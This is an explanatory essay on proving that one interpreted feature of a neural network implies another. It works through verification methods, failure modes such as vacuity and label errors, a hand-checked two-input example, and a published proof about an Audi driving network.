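# Proving that one learned feature implies another: formal guarantees that rest on an interpretation of a neural network

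## The proposal and the terms needed to state it

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern image recognisers and chatbots, computes a series of numbers on its way from input to output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. Formal verification, which comes from software engineering, is the practice of proving mathematically that a program behaves as required on every input in a stated set. A conditional feature guarantee combines the two approaches. It is a proof that whenever one internal quantity of a network lies in a certain range, another quantity also lies in a certain range, with interpretability research supplying the meaning of both. For example, one might try to prove that whenever a driving network detects a bend to the right, it does not steer far to the left. The proof would not need to explain how the network uses the bend to compute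 the steering angle.

### Activations, features and readouts

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer with this function turns a list h into ReLU(Wh + b), where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Training sets W and b, which then stay fixed, while the layer's outputs, called its activations, depend on the input. The first layer's input is a list of pixel brightnesses in an image network and an encoding of tokens (words and word fragments) in a language model.

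Developers design the training process but do not choose the weights by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. A neuron, meaning one position in a layer's list of activations, often stands for more than one thing. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a single neuron that responds to pictures of cats and also to pictures of cars. A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores many more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and allowing some overlap between them. This is possible because, although a layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are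 *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Bereska and Gavves illustrate this with a toy model that squeezes five features into two dimensions and then tries to recover them. More of the features fit when each one occurs more rarely.

The overlap complicates proofs about features because it can make an absent feature register as present. Suppose two features have directions of length one whose dot product is 0.2. If the first feature is absent and the second is present at strength 5, a measurement along the first direction still gives 1. This exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the first feature counts as present.

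Researchers disagree about what a feature is. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of a network's representation that do not decompose into simpler independent factors. A forum essay subtitled *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* reports that people also tend to define them as the primitives of the algorithm that the network implements, and objects that there may be no unique clean algorithm. For a proof, it is enough to call a feature any quantity, computed from a network's activations, that researchers take to stand for something. The concept is the human notion that the feature supposedly stands for ("the road bends right"). The readout is the exact formula that computes the feature's value from the activations.

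The simplest readout is the activation of one neuron. A more common one is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, compared with a threshold. Sharkey and colleagues divide the field into two approaches, either of which can produce a readout. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a concept, collect examples with and without it, and train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations. In reverse engineering, they start with the network, split it into components by some general method, and then ask what each component does.

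The best-known general method for the splitting is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder maps a list of activations h to a much longer list z, in which training pushes most entries to zero. Its decoder is trained to rebuild h from z as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each entry of z. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford University website, describes these directions as a dictionary of candidate features and z as a record of which are active and how strongly. Training doesn't specify which concepts to find, so a person or another model has to name the entries afterwards. The commentary also relays the complaint that training these networks is "more art than science".

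A transcoder has the same structure, but it is trained to take the *input* of one of the model's layers and reproduce that layer's *output*. It computes the output through a few active features, which take the place of the layer's own computation. Either device can serve as a replacement network, which is a readable substitute for part of the original model.

### What a verifier does

*How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?*, an essay on John Regehr's blog, defines formal verification as "using mathematical techniques to convincingly argue that a piece of software implements a specification." For a neural network, the user gives the verifier the network with all its weights, a domain D of inputs, and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier then searches for a proof that no input in D produces a forbidden output. It may find a proof, find a counterexample, or stop without finding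 either.

A typical domain is the set of all images in which every pixel lies within some small distance of its value in a given photograph. That set is infinite, or at least too large to check one image at a time. The same is true of text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. The verifier therefore has to reason about many inputs at once. The basic method is bound propagation, which starts with a whole region of inputs and computes, for each layer in turn, a region certain to contain every possible output of that layer.

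A network with one input and two neurons shows the procedure. Its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), its domain is all x between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier adds the ranges and concludes that y lies between 0 and 2. That range includes values above 1.5, so the verifier cannot yet declare the property proved. The property is true because the two neurons are never positive together, which keeps y from exceeding 1, but adding the ranges ignores this connection between them.

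The verifier can recover the bound y ≤ 1 by splitting the domain at zero. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always 0, so y is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is always 0, and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the domain, so this completes the proof. However, in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every neuron the verifier has to split on.

A verifier of this kind is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved, though it may fail to prove a true one. Soundness distinguishes it from testing, since a network can pass a million tests and still fail on the next input.

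### The specification problem

All this assumes that someone can write down the domain and the forbidden outputs, which is easy for some requirements. Regehr's blog gives the example "no execution of the system dereferences a null pointer", a common programming fault that the rules of the programming language define exactly. The essay compares this with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and says "we know extremely little" about what verifying such a specification would involve. The law is hard to specify because it refers to things in the world. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, on Hillel Wayne's website, makes the same point with a program that should tell parks from birds. Pictures of parks and birds are only examples of these concepts, and a specification would have to define the concepts themselves mathematically.

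This difficulty is especially acute for neural networks, because people use them for the tasks whose concepts nobody can formalise. "An image of a road that bends right", for example, is hard to define as a set of pixel values, because the same bend at dusk, in snow, or from a metre further left gives different values in nearly every pixel. A small box around one photograph is easy to write down, but it contains only that scene with some noise added and leaves out almost every other right-hand bend. "A harmful request" is no easier to write as a constraint on tokens, since a rewording can change every token while the request stays just as harmful.

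But a network that performs well on such a task must have learned some way to tell the cases apart. If researchers could find that distinction in the network's activations, they could write the specification in terms of it.

### The exchange under the forum post

On 8 July 2023 scasper, whose profile on the forum LessWrong links to a website under the name Stephen Casper, published "Eight Strategies for Tackling the Hard Part of the Alignment Problem". (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) In the comments, a reader asked about combining formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. The reader called specification one of the main problems in verification, and suggested that it might be more tractable to state the safety property in terms of the network's learned features rather than raw inputs and outputs.

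scasper replied, with the caveat of not working on the subject, by asking: "wouldn't this take the formal out of formal verification?" If so, scasper was inclined to think of the idea as a form of ambitious mechanistic interpretability.

The reader answered that the result would be formal *conditional on* the interpretation of a neuron, feature or subnetwork, and conceded that this "isn't formal in strongest sense". It could still give some guarantees without a full understanding of how a model does a bad thing. The reader wrote such a guarantee as {feature B=b | feature A=a}. Proving it requires interpretability research to establish what A and B mean, but doesn't require knowing the mechanism that connects B to A. The reader ended by admitting, in brackets, that they were struggling to come up with more concrete examples.

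Once the readouts of A and B are specified, the claim that B takes one value whenever A takes another is a mathematical statement about sums, products and thresholds, and a verifier can treat it as rigorously as a claim about pixels. The step from readout to concept remains informal, and scasper's objection still applies there. Every verified program has a step like this. *Beliefs about Formal Methods and AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes the gap between specification and implementation, which a proof closes, from the gap between world and specification, which it leaves open. The proposal moves the second gap, because one has to trust that a certain weighted sum of activations captures a right-hand bend, rather than that some constraint on pixels does. Whether this is an improvement depends on how trustworthy such labels are, which has to be tested by experiment.

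The suggestion that this is ambitious mechanistic interpretability seems less apt. According to Bereska and Gavves, that field aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. The reader in the comments wanted to know only what two quantities mean, without an account of the computation between them.

### The statement in full

The formula in the comment has no quantifier, and a guarantee needs one. Written out, with D for the domain, S for a set of values of A and T for a set of values of B, it reads:

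**for all x in D: if A(x) is in S, then B(x) is in T.**

Here A and B are readouts, so A(x) is the number we get by running the network on x and applying A's formula to the activations. We can state the guarantee in a form a verifier accepts by building a slightly larger network that outputs A(x) and B(x), and forbidding every output pair with A(x) in S and B(x) outside T. The guarantee holds exactly when no input in D produces a forbidden pair.

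The statement does not require A to come before B in the network. "If A is in S then B is in T" is logically equivalent to "if B is outside T then A is outside S". We can also condition on the network's final answer and draw a conclusion about something inside it.

A proof can start in the middle of the network, with a set H of activations as its domain, so that it covers only the later layers. The condition on A is then simple, often a single inequality on those activations, and the proof is shorter. If H contains all the activations that inputs in D produce, the result also holds for D. But H will usually also contain combinations of activations that no input produces, and the verifier may find a counterexample among them. The proof then fails, even though the guarantee may hold over D.

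Either kind of domain contains far less than all possible inputs. The essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* asks for guarantees over bounded domains. It dismisses proofs that a large language model will never produce harmful output, on the ground that the unconstrained space of inputs is out of reach.

### Three meanings of "given"

The vertical bar in {feature B=b | feature A=a} comes from probability theory, where it means "given". The notation can express any of three different claims, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

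Under the implication reading, which is the one stated above, every input in D that puts A in S also puts B in T, so a single exception makes the claim false.

The probabilistic reading is that B is *usually* in T when A is in S, for inputs drawn from some distribution. If a million equally likely inputs satisfy the condition on A and one of them violates the conclusion about B, the conditional probability is 0.999999 but the implication is false. That difference may not matter in ordinary use, but it matters a great deal when somebody is deliberately searching for the exception. A proved implication does make the conditional probability 1 under every distribution over D that gives the condition positive probability.

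Interpretability researchers often mean the effect of an intervention instead. To test whether A has a causal influence on B, they run the network, overwrite the activations so that A takes a chosen value, let the remaining layers continue, and see what happens to B. An implication can hold even when this intervention has no effect. Suppose A and B are both copies of an input x that is either 0 or 1. Then "if A = 1 then B = 1" holds for every input. But if x is 0 and the researchers set A to 1, B stays at 0, because both features depend on x and neither acts on the other.

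A strong enough intervention result does yield the implication. Suppose that for every input x in D, setting A to any value in S puts B in T. If A already lies in S on some x, setting A to the value it already has changes nothing, so B must already be in T. Published intervention results rarely have this form because they usually report an average effect over a sample of inputs.

The reader who commented on the forum post wrote about proving, guarantees, and staying agnostic about the mechanism, and interpreting the proposal as an implication fits all three. An implication suits a monitor that observes A in a running system and is used to infer B. It would be the wrong basis for trying to change B by editing A.

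### How a true guarantee can mislead

If no input in D puts A in S, then "if A is in S then B is in T" is true for any B and any T, and a proof of it is a vacuous guarantee. The remedy is to exhibit at least one input in D that puts A in S, and preferably many of the kind one cares about. The forum post *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* uses "vacuous" more loosely, for a bound that is correct but uninformative, such as a proof that a model's accuracy lies between 0% and 100%. A related problem is a guarantee that holds because B is in T for every input in D, which may be worth having but does not depend on A.

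Other failures concern the link between the proof and the world. A label error is a mismatch between a feature's readout and the concept the feature is named after. The overlapping directions described earlier can cause one, and so can training a probe on poorly chosen examples, because the probe may respond to something that accompanies the concept instead. For example, a probe for right-hand bends may respond to wet tarmac if most of the right-hand bends in the training pictures were photographed in the rain.

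The label errors that undermine a guarantee are misses by the feature in its condition and false alarms by the feature in its conclusion. Suppose a chatbot should refuse every harmful request, and the proved guarantee is that whenever the "harmful request" feature is active, the "refusal" feature is active too. To conclude that the chatbot refuses every harmful request, we also need the first feature to be active on all of them and the second to be inactive whenever the model is about to comply. The argument still holds if the first feature is also active on some innocent requests, or if the model sometimes refuses without the second being active.

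A domain error is a mismatch between the inputs or activations that a proof covers and those that occur in use. For example, a guarantee proved for small variations of a thousand photographs does not extend to other photographs.

With these terms, one can say fairly exactly what "formal conditional on the interpretation" means. Suppose the chatbot complies with a harmful request. If the request lies inside D and the first feature detected it, then by the proof the refusal feature was active, even though the chatbot did not refuse. Every failure therefore involves an input outside D, a harmful request that the first feature missed, or a refusal feature that was active without a refusal, so the total failure rate cannot exceed the sum of these three rates. As an invented example, if one input in a thousand falls outside D, twenty in a thousand are harmful requests that the first feature misses,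 and on five in a thousand the refusal feature is active without a refusal, then at most 26 inputs in a thousand are harmful requests that the chatbot answers. The proof adds nothing to that total, but the three rates are estimated from samples, and an adversary can raise them by choosing the inputs.

Replacement error is the mismatch between a replacement network and the computation it stands in for, and it arises only with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. If researchers use a sparse autoencoder only to read the original activations, its encoder is just another formula, and there is no replacement error. If they replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones and verify the result, they have proved something about a different network. The conclusion carries back to the original if they can also prove a bound on the distance between the rebuilt and real activations for every input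 in D. Suppose B is a weighted sum of the rebuilt activations, which are always within ε of the real ones. Switching back to the real activations then changes B by at most ε times the length of its weight vector, so the proof still holds if its margin is at least that large. The average reconstruction error, which training reduces, does not provide such a bound.

### Needing the weights and needing an explanation

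Proving something about a network over a large domain requires its weights, because the proof reasons about the arithmetic they define. The proposal is "agnostic about the mechanism" in the sense that it aims to do without a human-understandable explanation of those weights, meaning an account of which components do what and why B follows A.

Some proofs provide no explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the extreme case, a brute-force proof that runs the network on every possible input and checks the results. This proof gives the tightest possible bound and requires no insight, but it is very long, and for most networks it is too long to carry out.

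Jason Gross, who works on shorter proofs of this kind, argued in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 40, 2025) that proofs of reasonable size require understanding, and that finding them is "in some sense" "understanding-complete". This counts against the proposal because, if it holds generally, a researcher who doesn't try to understand the mechanism will end up with either a proof too long to carry out or bounds too loose to establish anything.

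The two-neuron network from earlier computes the absolute value of x, so y cannot exceed 1. Suppose a larger network adds up a hundred such pairs, each with its own input between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the total never exceeds 150. The true maximum is 100. Adding the neurons' ranges gives an upper bound of 200, and each split on an input lowers that bound by 1. A verifier that can only split inputs therefore needs fifty splits along every branch, which makes 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Someone who recognises that each pair computes an absolute value can use the same short argument to bound each of the hundred outputs by 1, then add the bounds to get 100.

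But an automatic method also works. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to exactly 1. A verifier that bounds every neuron by a straight line instead of a fixed range, as many now do, therefore gets the exact maximum of 100 without any splits. Its rule applies to any ReLU and doesn't use the idea of absolute value, so a generic method can replace understanding on this network. Real networks are harder, and we can only find out case by case how well generic methods work on them.

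## A two-input network in which the implication can be proved by hand

The reader who proposed these guarantees struggled to find a concrete example. A network small enough to check by hand provides one, and it also lets us quantify the ways a true guarantee can mislead.

Consider a layer with two activations, h1 and h2, each between 0 and 1. Every pair (h1, h2) is then a point in the unit square, which serves as the domain. Feature A is on when h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. The next layer computes

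u1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) and u2 = ReLU(h1 − h2),

and feature B is on when b = 2·u1 − u2 is at least 0.4. The guarantee to prove is that B is on at every point of the square where A is on. Here are the values at six points:

| (h1, h2) | h1 + h2 | A | u1 | u2 | b | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | on | 1 | 0 | 2 | on |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | on | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | on |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | on |
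| (0.6, 0.7) | 1.3 | off | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | on |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| (1, 0) | 1 | off | 0 | 1 | −1 | off |

B can be on without A, as at (0.6, 0.7), so the implication runs in one direction only.

A verifier would look for a counterexample, a point with h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5 and b < 0.4. Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard format for such queries, could refer only to a network's inputs and outputs, so a user had to add A and B as extra outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version in which queries can also put conditions on activations inside the network.

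### Why ranges are not enough

Bound propagation starts from the ranges of h1 and h2. Both h1 + h2 − 1 and h1 − h2 lie between −1 and 1, so u1 and u2 lie between 0 and 1, and b lies between −1 and 2. That range includes values below 0.4, so these bounds don't rule out that B is off.

The ranges here are exact, since b equals −1 at (1, 0) and 2 at (1, 1), whereas those for the absolute-value network in the previous section were too loose. This attempt fails because it does not use the condition that A is on.

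One way to use the condition is to shrink the ranges. If h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5 and neither h1 nor h2 exceeds 1, then both are at least 0.5. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that does this for any box of activations and any single linear condition. Over the smaller square, u1 lies between 0 and 1 and u2 lies between 0 and 0.5, so b lies between −0.5 and 2. These bounds are tighter, but they still don't prove the guarantee.

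Part of the trouble now is that the computed range is too wide. The value −0.5 combines u1 = 0, which occurs only at (0.5, 0.5), with u2 = 0.5, which occurs only at (1, 0.5), so no single input produces both. Redesigning the network can't always avoid this problem. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any ReLU network that classifies even three points on a line, some true claim about its robustness can't be proved using ranges alone.

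Removing the looseness would not be enough either, because the smaller square still contains points where A is off, such as (0.5, 0.5), where b is 0.

### The proof

The proof succeeds if we keep A's condition as an inequality. Since h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5, the quantity h1 + h2 − 1 is at least 0.5, and so is u1. For u2, we know that h1 is at most 1 and h2 is at least 0.5, so h1 − h2 is at most 0.5, and so is u2. Therefore

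b = 2·u1 − u2 ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

This is 0.1 above the threshold of 0.4. The bound cannot be improved, because b equals 0.5 at (1, 0.5).

Verifiers can do this automatically. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) distinguishes intervals, which keep one range per variable, from polyhedra, which keep linear inequalities between variables. Polyhedra are more precise but usually require more computation. Zhou and colleagues avoid most of that extra computation by bounding one neuron at a time, subject to the inequality. With a single condition, the calculation only requires optimizing one number, and the bound is exact for any quantity that is linear in the activations.

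They demonstrate the method on their own two-input network, where the goal is to prove that the output is never negative. One branch of the proof covers the case in which a particular ReLU is inactive, which gives an inequality on the inputs. In this branch, plain bound propagation over the whole domain gives a lower bound of −19/6 on the output. Shrinking the box raises the bound to −2, and keeping the inequality itself completes the proof for the branch. A's condition has the same form, a weighted sum compared with a constant, so existing methods can use it unchanged. However, if the domain is a set of images or texts several layers earlier, A's condition is no longer linear in the input, and the verifier has to approximate it.

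The hand proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Roy and colleagues point out that many verifiers make the same assumption, so their proofs may not hold for the program that actually runs. In this example, the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic are around a millionth or less, far smaller than the margin of 0.1.

### A different mechanism with the same guarantee

A different second layer could compute b = h1 + h2 − 1, without any ReLU and without comparing h1 to h2. Whenever A is on, b is again at least 0.5, so the same guarantee holds with the same margin. Someone who knows only that the guarantee is true can't tell which of the two networks it describes. But the networks behave differently outside the square, which matters if someone relies on the guarantee there.

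### Changing the domain, the threshold or the label

If the activations can reach 2 instead of 1, the implication fails. At (1.5, 0), A is on, but u1 is 0.5, u2 is 1.5 and b is −0.5, so B is off. Even a slightly larger domain can break the implication. If the activations range from 0 to c, with c between 1 and 1.5, the lowest value of b with A on is 2.5 − 2c, which falls below 0.4 once c exceeds 1.05. This error could easily occur in practice, because ReLU activations have no built-in upper limit. A researcher who takes the limit of 1 from the largest values in a sample can't be sure that the next input will stay within it. The alternative network doesn't have this problem, because its b is at least 0.5 wherever A is on, even outside the square.

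Raising A's threshold from 1.5 to 2.1 makes the guarantee vacuous, because h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 in the square and so A is never on. A verifier won't necessarily flag this. The method of Zhou and colleagues counts a case as verified when its conditions contradict one another, which is logically correct and saves work inside a larger proof.

Hardware engineers met this problem long ago. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of a requirement that every request be followed by an acknowledgment, which a system satisfies vacuously if it never produces a request. They cite researchers at IBM who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. One way to check for vacuity is to replace the conclusion with something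 that is always false and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the condition never occurs. With A's original threshold, the second proof fails, as it should, because A is on at (1, 1). That point rules out vacuity over the square, but ruling it out for the whole network would require an actual input that turns A on.

As an example of a label error, suppose A is labeled as detecting a concept, and the concept is present in an input that produces (1, 0.4). A's sum is 1.4, so A is off. The values of u1, u2 and b are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so B is off too. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only points where A is on, but anyone who reads it as "whenever the concept is present, B is on" will be wrong about this input. Misses of this kind occur in real sparse autoencoders. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes earlier work on "feature absorption",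 in which a general feature such as "math" stays off because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active instead.

Lowering A's threshold to 1.4 would turn A on for this input, but it would also make the guarantee false. With a threshold of t between 1 and 2, the lowest value of b when A is on is 3t − 4, which reaches 0.4 only if t is at least about 1.47. A more sensitive readout for A makes the label more reliable, but the guarantee must then cover more inputs, and B may be off for some of the added ones.

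### Turning A on from outside

An implication that holds over a domain may fail after an intervention. At (1, 0), A is off and b is −1. Suppose a researcher turns A on by adding 0.25 to both activations. At the new point, (1.25, 0.25), the sum is 1.5, u1 is 0.5, u2 is 1 and b is 0, so A is on and B is off. The guarantee is still true because it covers only the square, and the new point lies outside it.

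The intervention raised b from −1 to 0, but other ways of turning A on have a larger effect. Adding 0.5 to h2 alone also brings the sum to 1.5, yet it leads to (1, 0.5), which is inside the square, where B is on. "Turn A on" therefore doesn't specify a single experiment. In the alternative network both edits give b = 0.5, so the effect of an intervention depends on the mechanism, even though the guarantee doesn't.

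This guarantee covers every point of the square, whether or not any input produces it, so any edit that stays in the square and leaves A on must also leave B on. A guarantee proved only over inputs can fail after such an edit. Suppose the network has one input x between 0 and 1, and h1 and h2 both equal x. Then u2 is 0 for every input, so "if A is on, u2 is 0" is true. Editing the activations to (1, 0.5) keeps each within its usual range and turns A on, but u2 becomes 0.5.

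Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study how often interventions create such unnatural combinations. One common method copies some activations from one run of the network into another. They prove that some of the resulting combinations will fall outside the natural set unless the natural activations fill an axis-aligned box. They also construct a small ReLU network with two classes and add the average difference between the classes to members of one class. This flips the network's decision as intended, but in one of the two cases only by activating a neuron that is inactive on every natural input. Such an experiment can appear to confirm a hypothesis about the network while relying on a pathway that the network never normally uses.

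In language models, this problem is close to unavoidable. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, for models with smooth activation functions such as GELU, the steered activations almost surely match no state that any prompt can produce. This is because there are only countably many prompts, so they reach almost none of the continuous space of activations. A guarantee proved over prompts therefore covers essentially no steered states. This is a reason to start a proof in the middle of the network if one intends to intervene there, because a guarantee proved over a region of activations covers any steered state that lands in that region.

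### Replacing the activations with approximations

Suppose now that the proof concerns activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, each of which may differ from the real one by up to δ. Then h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 can each be off by up to 2δ. ReLU never enlarges an error, so u1 and u2 are also off by at most 2δ, and b = 2·u1 − u2 by at most 6δ. The margin of 0.1 therefore covers the replacement error as long as δ is at most 1/60, or about 0.017. This bound is slightly looser than necessary because it treats the errors in u1 and u2 as independent. A more careful calculation gives 4δ, which allows δ up to 1/40.

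The 1/60 figure assumes that A is also read from the rebuilt activations. If A is read from the real ones, a sum of 1.5 guarantees a sum of only 1.5 − 2δ after rebuilding. By the formula 3t − 4, this lowers the bound by another 6δ and halves the tolerance to 1/120.

All of this requires a δ that holds throughout the domain. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an algorithm that can certify such a δ for a transcoder. It propagates a set of inputs through both the transcoder and the layer it replaces, bounds the difference between their outputs, and checks that every coordinate of the difference lies between −δ and δ. The running time grows linearly with the transcoder's width and quadratically with the model's width.

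### What changes in a transformer

In the example, h1 and h2 completely determine B. This is rarely true in a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so information can reach B without passing through the activations that A is read from. If such a bypass adds an amount r to b, then A being on guarantees only that b is at least 0.5 + r. To conclude that B is on, we need r to be at least −0.1 throughout the domain.

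In a transformer, B may also depend on other tokens, because attention layers take weighted averages across positions. Suppose B's value is an average of b at two tokens, with weight α on a token where A is on and 1 − α on a token where A may be off. At the first token b is at least 0.5, but at the other it can be as low as −1. The average can be as low as 1.5α − 1, so B is certain to be on only if α is at least 14/15, or about 93%. The network computes α from activations that also vary, so the verifier has to bound products of varying quantities.

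In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues present the first verifier for this architecture and identify these products and the dependence on every position as two of the main difficulties. Their domain lets the numerical encodings of specified words vary within set limits and holds all the others fixed. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) likewise proves robustness around one given input, for text classifiers. A conditional feature guarantee in a transformer needs the same kind of restriction. Its domain has to constrain the activations that determine A, the other tokens, and whatever reaches B by another path. Bound propagation in a language model has to carry the bounds on all of these through every layer.

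## A driving network: if the road bends right, do not steer far left

An early proof of this form, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019), concerns a network from the carmaker Audi that takes a camera image and outputs an orientation and the next waypoint for the car to follow. Engineers call this design direct perception, because the network goes from the image to a driving target without first listing the vehicles and lane markings in view. Audi's network was a hot standby, a backup that runs alongside the main system.

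The property to prove was that the network never suggests steering far left when the road in the image bends right. The suggested steering is the network's own output, so "far left" can be defined by linear inequalities on a few numbers. "The road bends right" has no such definition in terms of pixels, so only this condition needs interpreting.

### Learning the condition from examples

Cheng and colleagues filled this gap with a probe, which they called an input property characterizer. They trained it on the activations of one layer close to the output, using images that people had labelled by whether the road bends right. The probe's output, 1 for "bends right" and 0 otherwise, is the readout of A.

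The method requires the characterizer to classify every training image correctly. The proof then assumes that it is also correct on every other possible input, which the paper calls perfect generalization. This is a big assumption, because a flexible classifier can fit its training labels perfectly by memorising the examples, and the paper doesn't report how well the characterizer did on new images.

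Given the assumption, the question about roads reduces to whether the characterizer can output 1 while the network outputs a waypoint far to the left.

### Leaving out the early layers

A short lemma makes this question much easier to answer. An image x produces activations f(x) at the chosen layer, h is the characterizer, and g is the layers that follow. The lemma is that if no list of real numbers n has h(n) = 1 and g(n) far left, then no image x has h(f(x)) = 1 and g(f(x)) far left. If such an image existed, its activations f(x) would be such a list, which contradicts the assumption.

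The lemma is sound because the characterizer and the later layers depend on the image only through f(x). The verifier can therefore ignore whatever the early layers compute, along with the image's pixels, which can number in the millions. The Audi network's remaining layers used only ReLUs and batch normalization, which after training rescales and shifts each activation. This let Cheng and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the usual encoding, each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Solvers for these programs are exact, so they avoid the loose ranges that bound propagation produces.

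### Choosing which activations to cover

The simplest domain is all lists of real numbers, as in the lemma. But this domain includes a huge number of activations that no input produces, and a proof that starts in the middle of a network can fail because of them.

A second option is to propagate the full range of pixel values through the early layers to compute a region that contains f(x) for every possible image. A proof over this region still covers every image, but most possible images look nothing like a road. Cheng and colleagues report that verification from the full pixel range always produced counterexamples that experts rejected as too far from anything a camera would record, such as images without any texture.

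They therefore favoured a third option, building the region from the activations that the training images produce. If a neuron's values on those images run from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof covers that interval. New images can fall outside it, so the car needs a runtime monitor, a program that checks each new image's activations and raises a warning if they leave the region. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof assumes that the activations stay in the region, and the monitor checks this while the car drives.

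The monitor detects domain errors but not label errors. If the characterizer misses a right bend, the activations may still be ordinary, in which case the monitor gives no warning.

A car that runs this monitor could also run the characterizer and compare its output with the waypoint directly. That check would catch every violation of the implication, inside or outside the region, without a proof. The proof shows, before anyone drives the car, that the check will never raise an alarm while the activations stay in the region. This is valuable because an alarm in the middle of a bend leaves little time to react.

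When the monitor raises a warning, engineers can enlarge the region and prove the property again. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a race track by camera. They recorded the range of each neuron at one layer, added a buffer, let the car drive, and widened the ranges whenever an image produced values outside them. The new proof can reuse much of the old one, which contains a safe region for each later layer. If the network still maps the enlarged region into one of those safe regions, the old proof holds from that layer on.

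In a worked example, the old proof allowed a certain neuron to reach 12. After the inputs grew by a tenth, adding ranges gave a limit of 12.4, which exceeds 12, but an exact calculation showed that the true maximum was 6.2, so the old proof still applied. On the car's networks, re-proving the property over the larger domain took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time.

### Ranges and differences

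The minimum and maximum of each neuron define a box. Cheng and colleagues found that this box was often too coarse to prove anything useful, because it doesn't capture how the neurons vary together. So in some cases they also recorded the minimum and maximum difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer.

Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 1 on the training images but never differ by more than 0.1. The box is the whole unit square, but only 19% of it satisfies the limit on the difference. With five neurons in a row and the same limit on each neighbouring pair, less than 0.2% of the box remains.

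The two-input network from the previous section shows how this helps a proof. There b = 2·u1 − u2, where u2 = ReLU(h1 − h2), so a larger u2 lowers b. If h1 and h2 never differ by more than 0.1, then u2 is at most 0.1, and b is at least 0.9 whenever A is on, instead of 0.5. The guarantee also no longer depends on the upper limit of 1 on the activations. The counterexample at (1.5, 0), which broke the guarantee when the activations could reach 2, is now outside the domain.

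Of the 499,500 pairs in a layer of 1,000 neurons, only 999 are neighbours, and which neurons are neighbours is usually arbitrary. Checking only these pairs is attractive because a single vector subtraction computes all the differences, and the monitor has to repeat the check for every image. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also limits computation by using boxes rather than more complicated shapes. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe how that method gains precision by sorting the training activations into clusters and drawing a separate box around each.

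### What the solver could and could not prove

The training images came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Cheng and colleagues built a region containing the network's activations for every training image. They proved that, within this region, the network can't suggest steering to the far left when the characterizer outputs 1, which indicates a right bend. The guarantee isn't vacuous, because the region includes the activations for training images of right bends, and a characterizer that classifies every training image correctly outputs 1 on those.

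This guarantee is weak because it doesn't exclude driving straight on in a right bend, which also takes the car off the road. Cheng and colleagues tried to prove that the network never suggests steering straight when the road bends right, and could not. They suspect a limitation of the network. But the paper shows no image on which the network makes this mistake, and the proof could also have failed because the region contains a combination of activations that no road produces. The property they tried to prove is also harder to satisfy than the one about steering far left. On a very slight right bend, the correct waypoint is almost straight ahead, so a good network has little margin, whereas "far left" is a long way from correct on any right bend.

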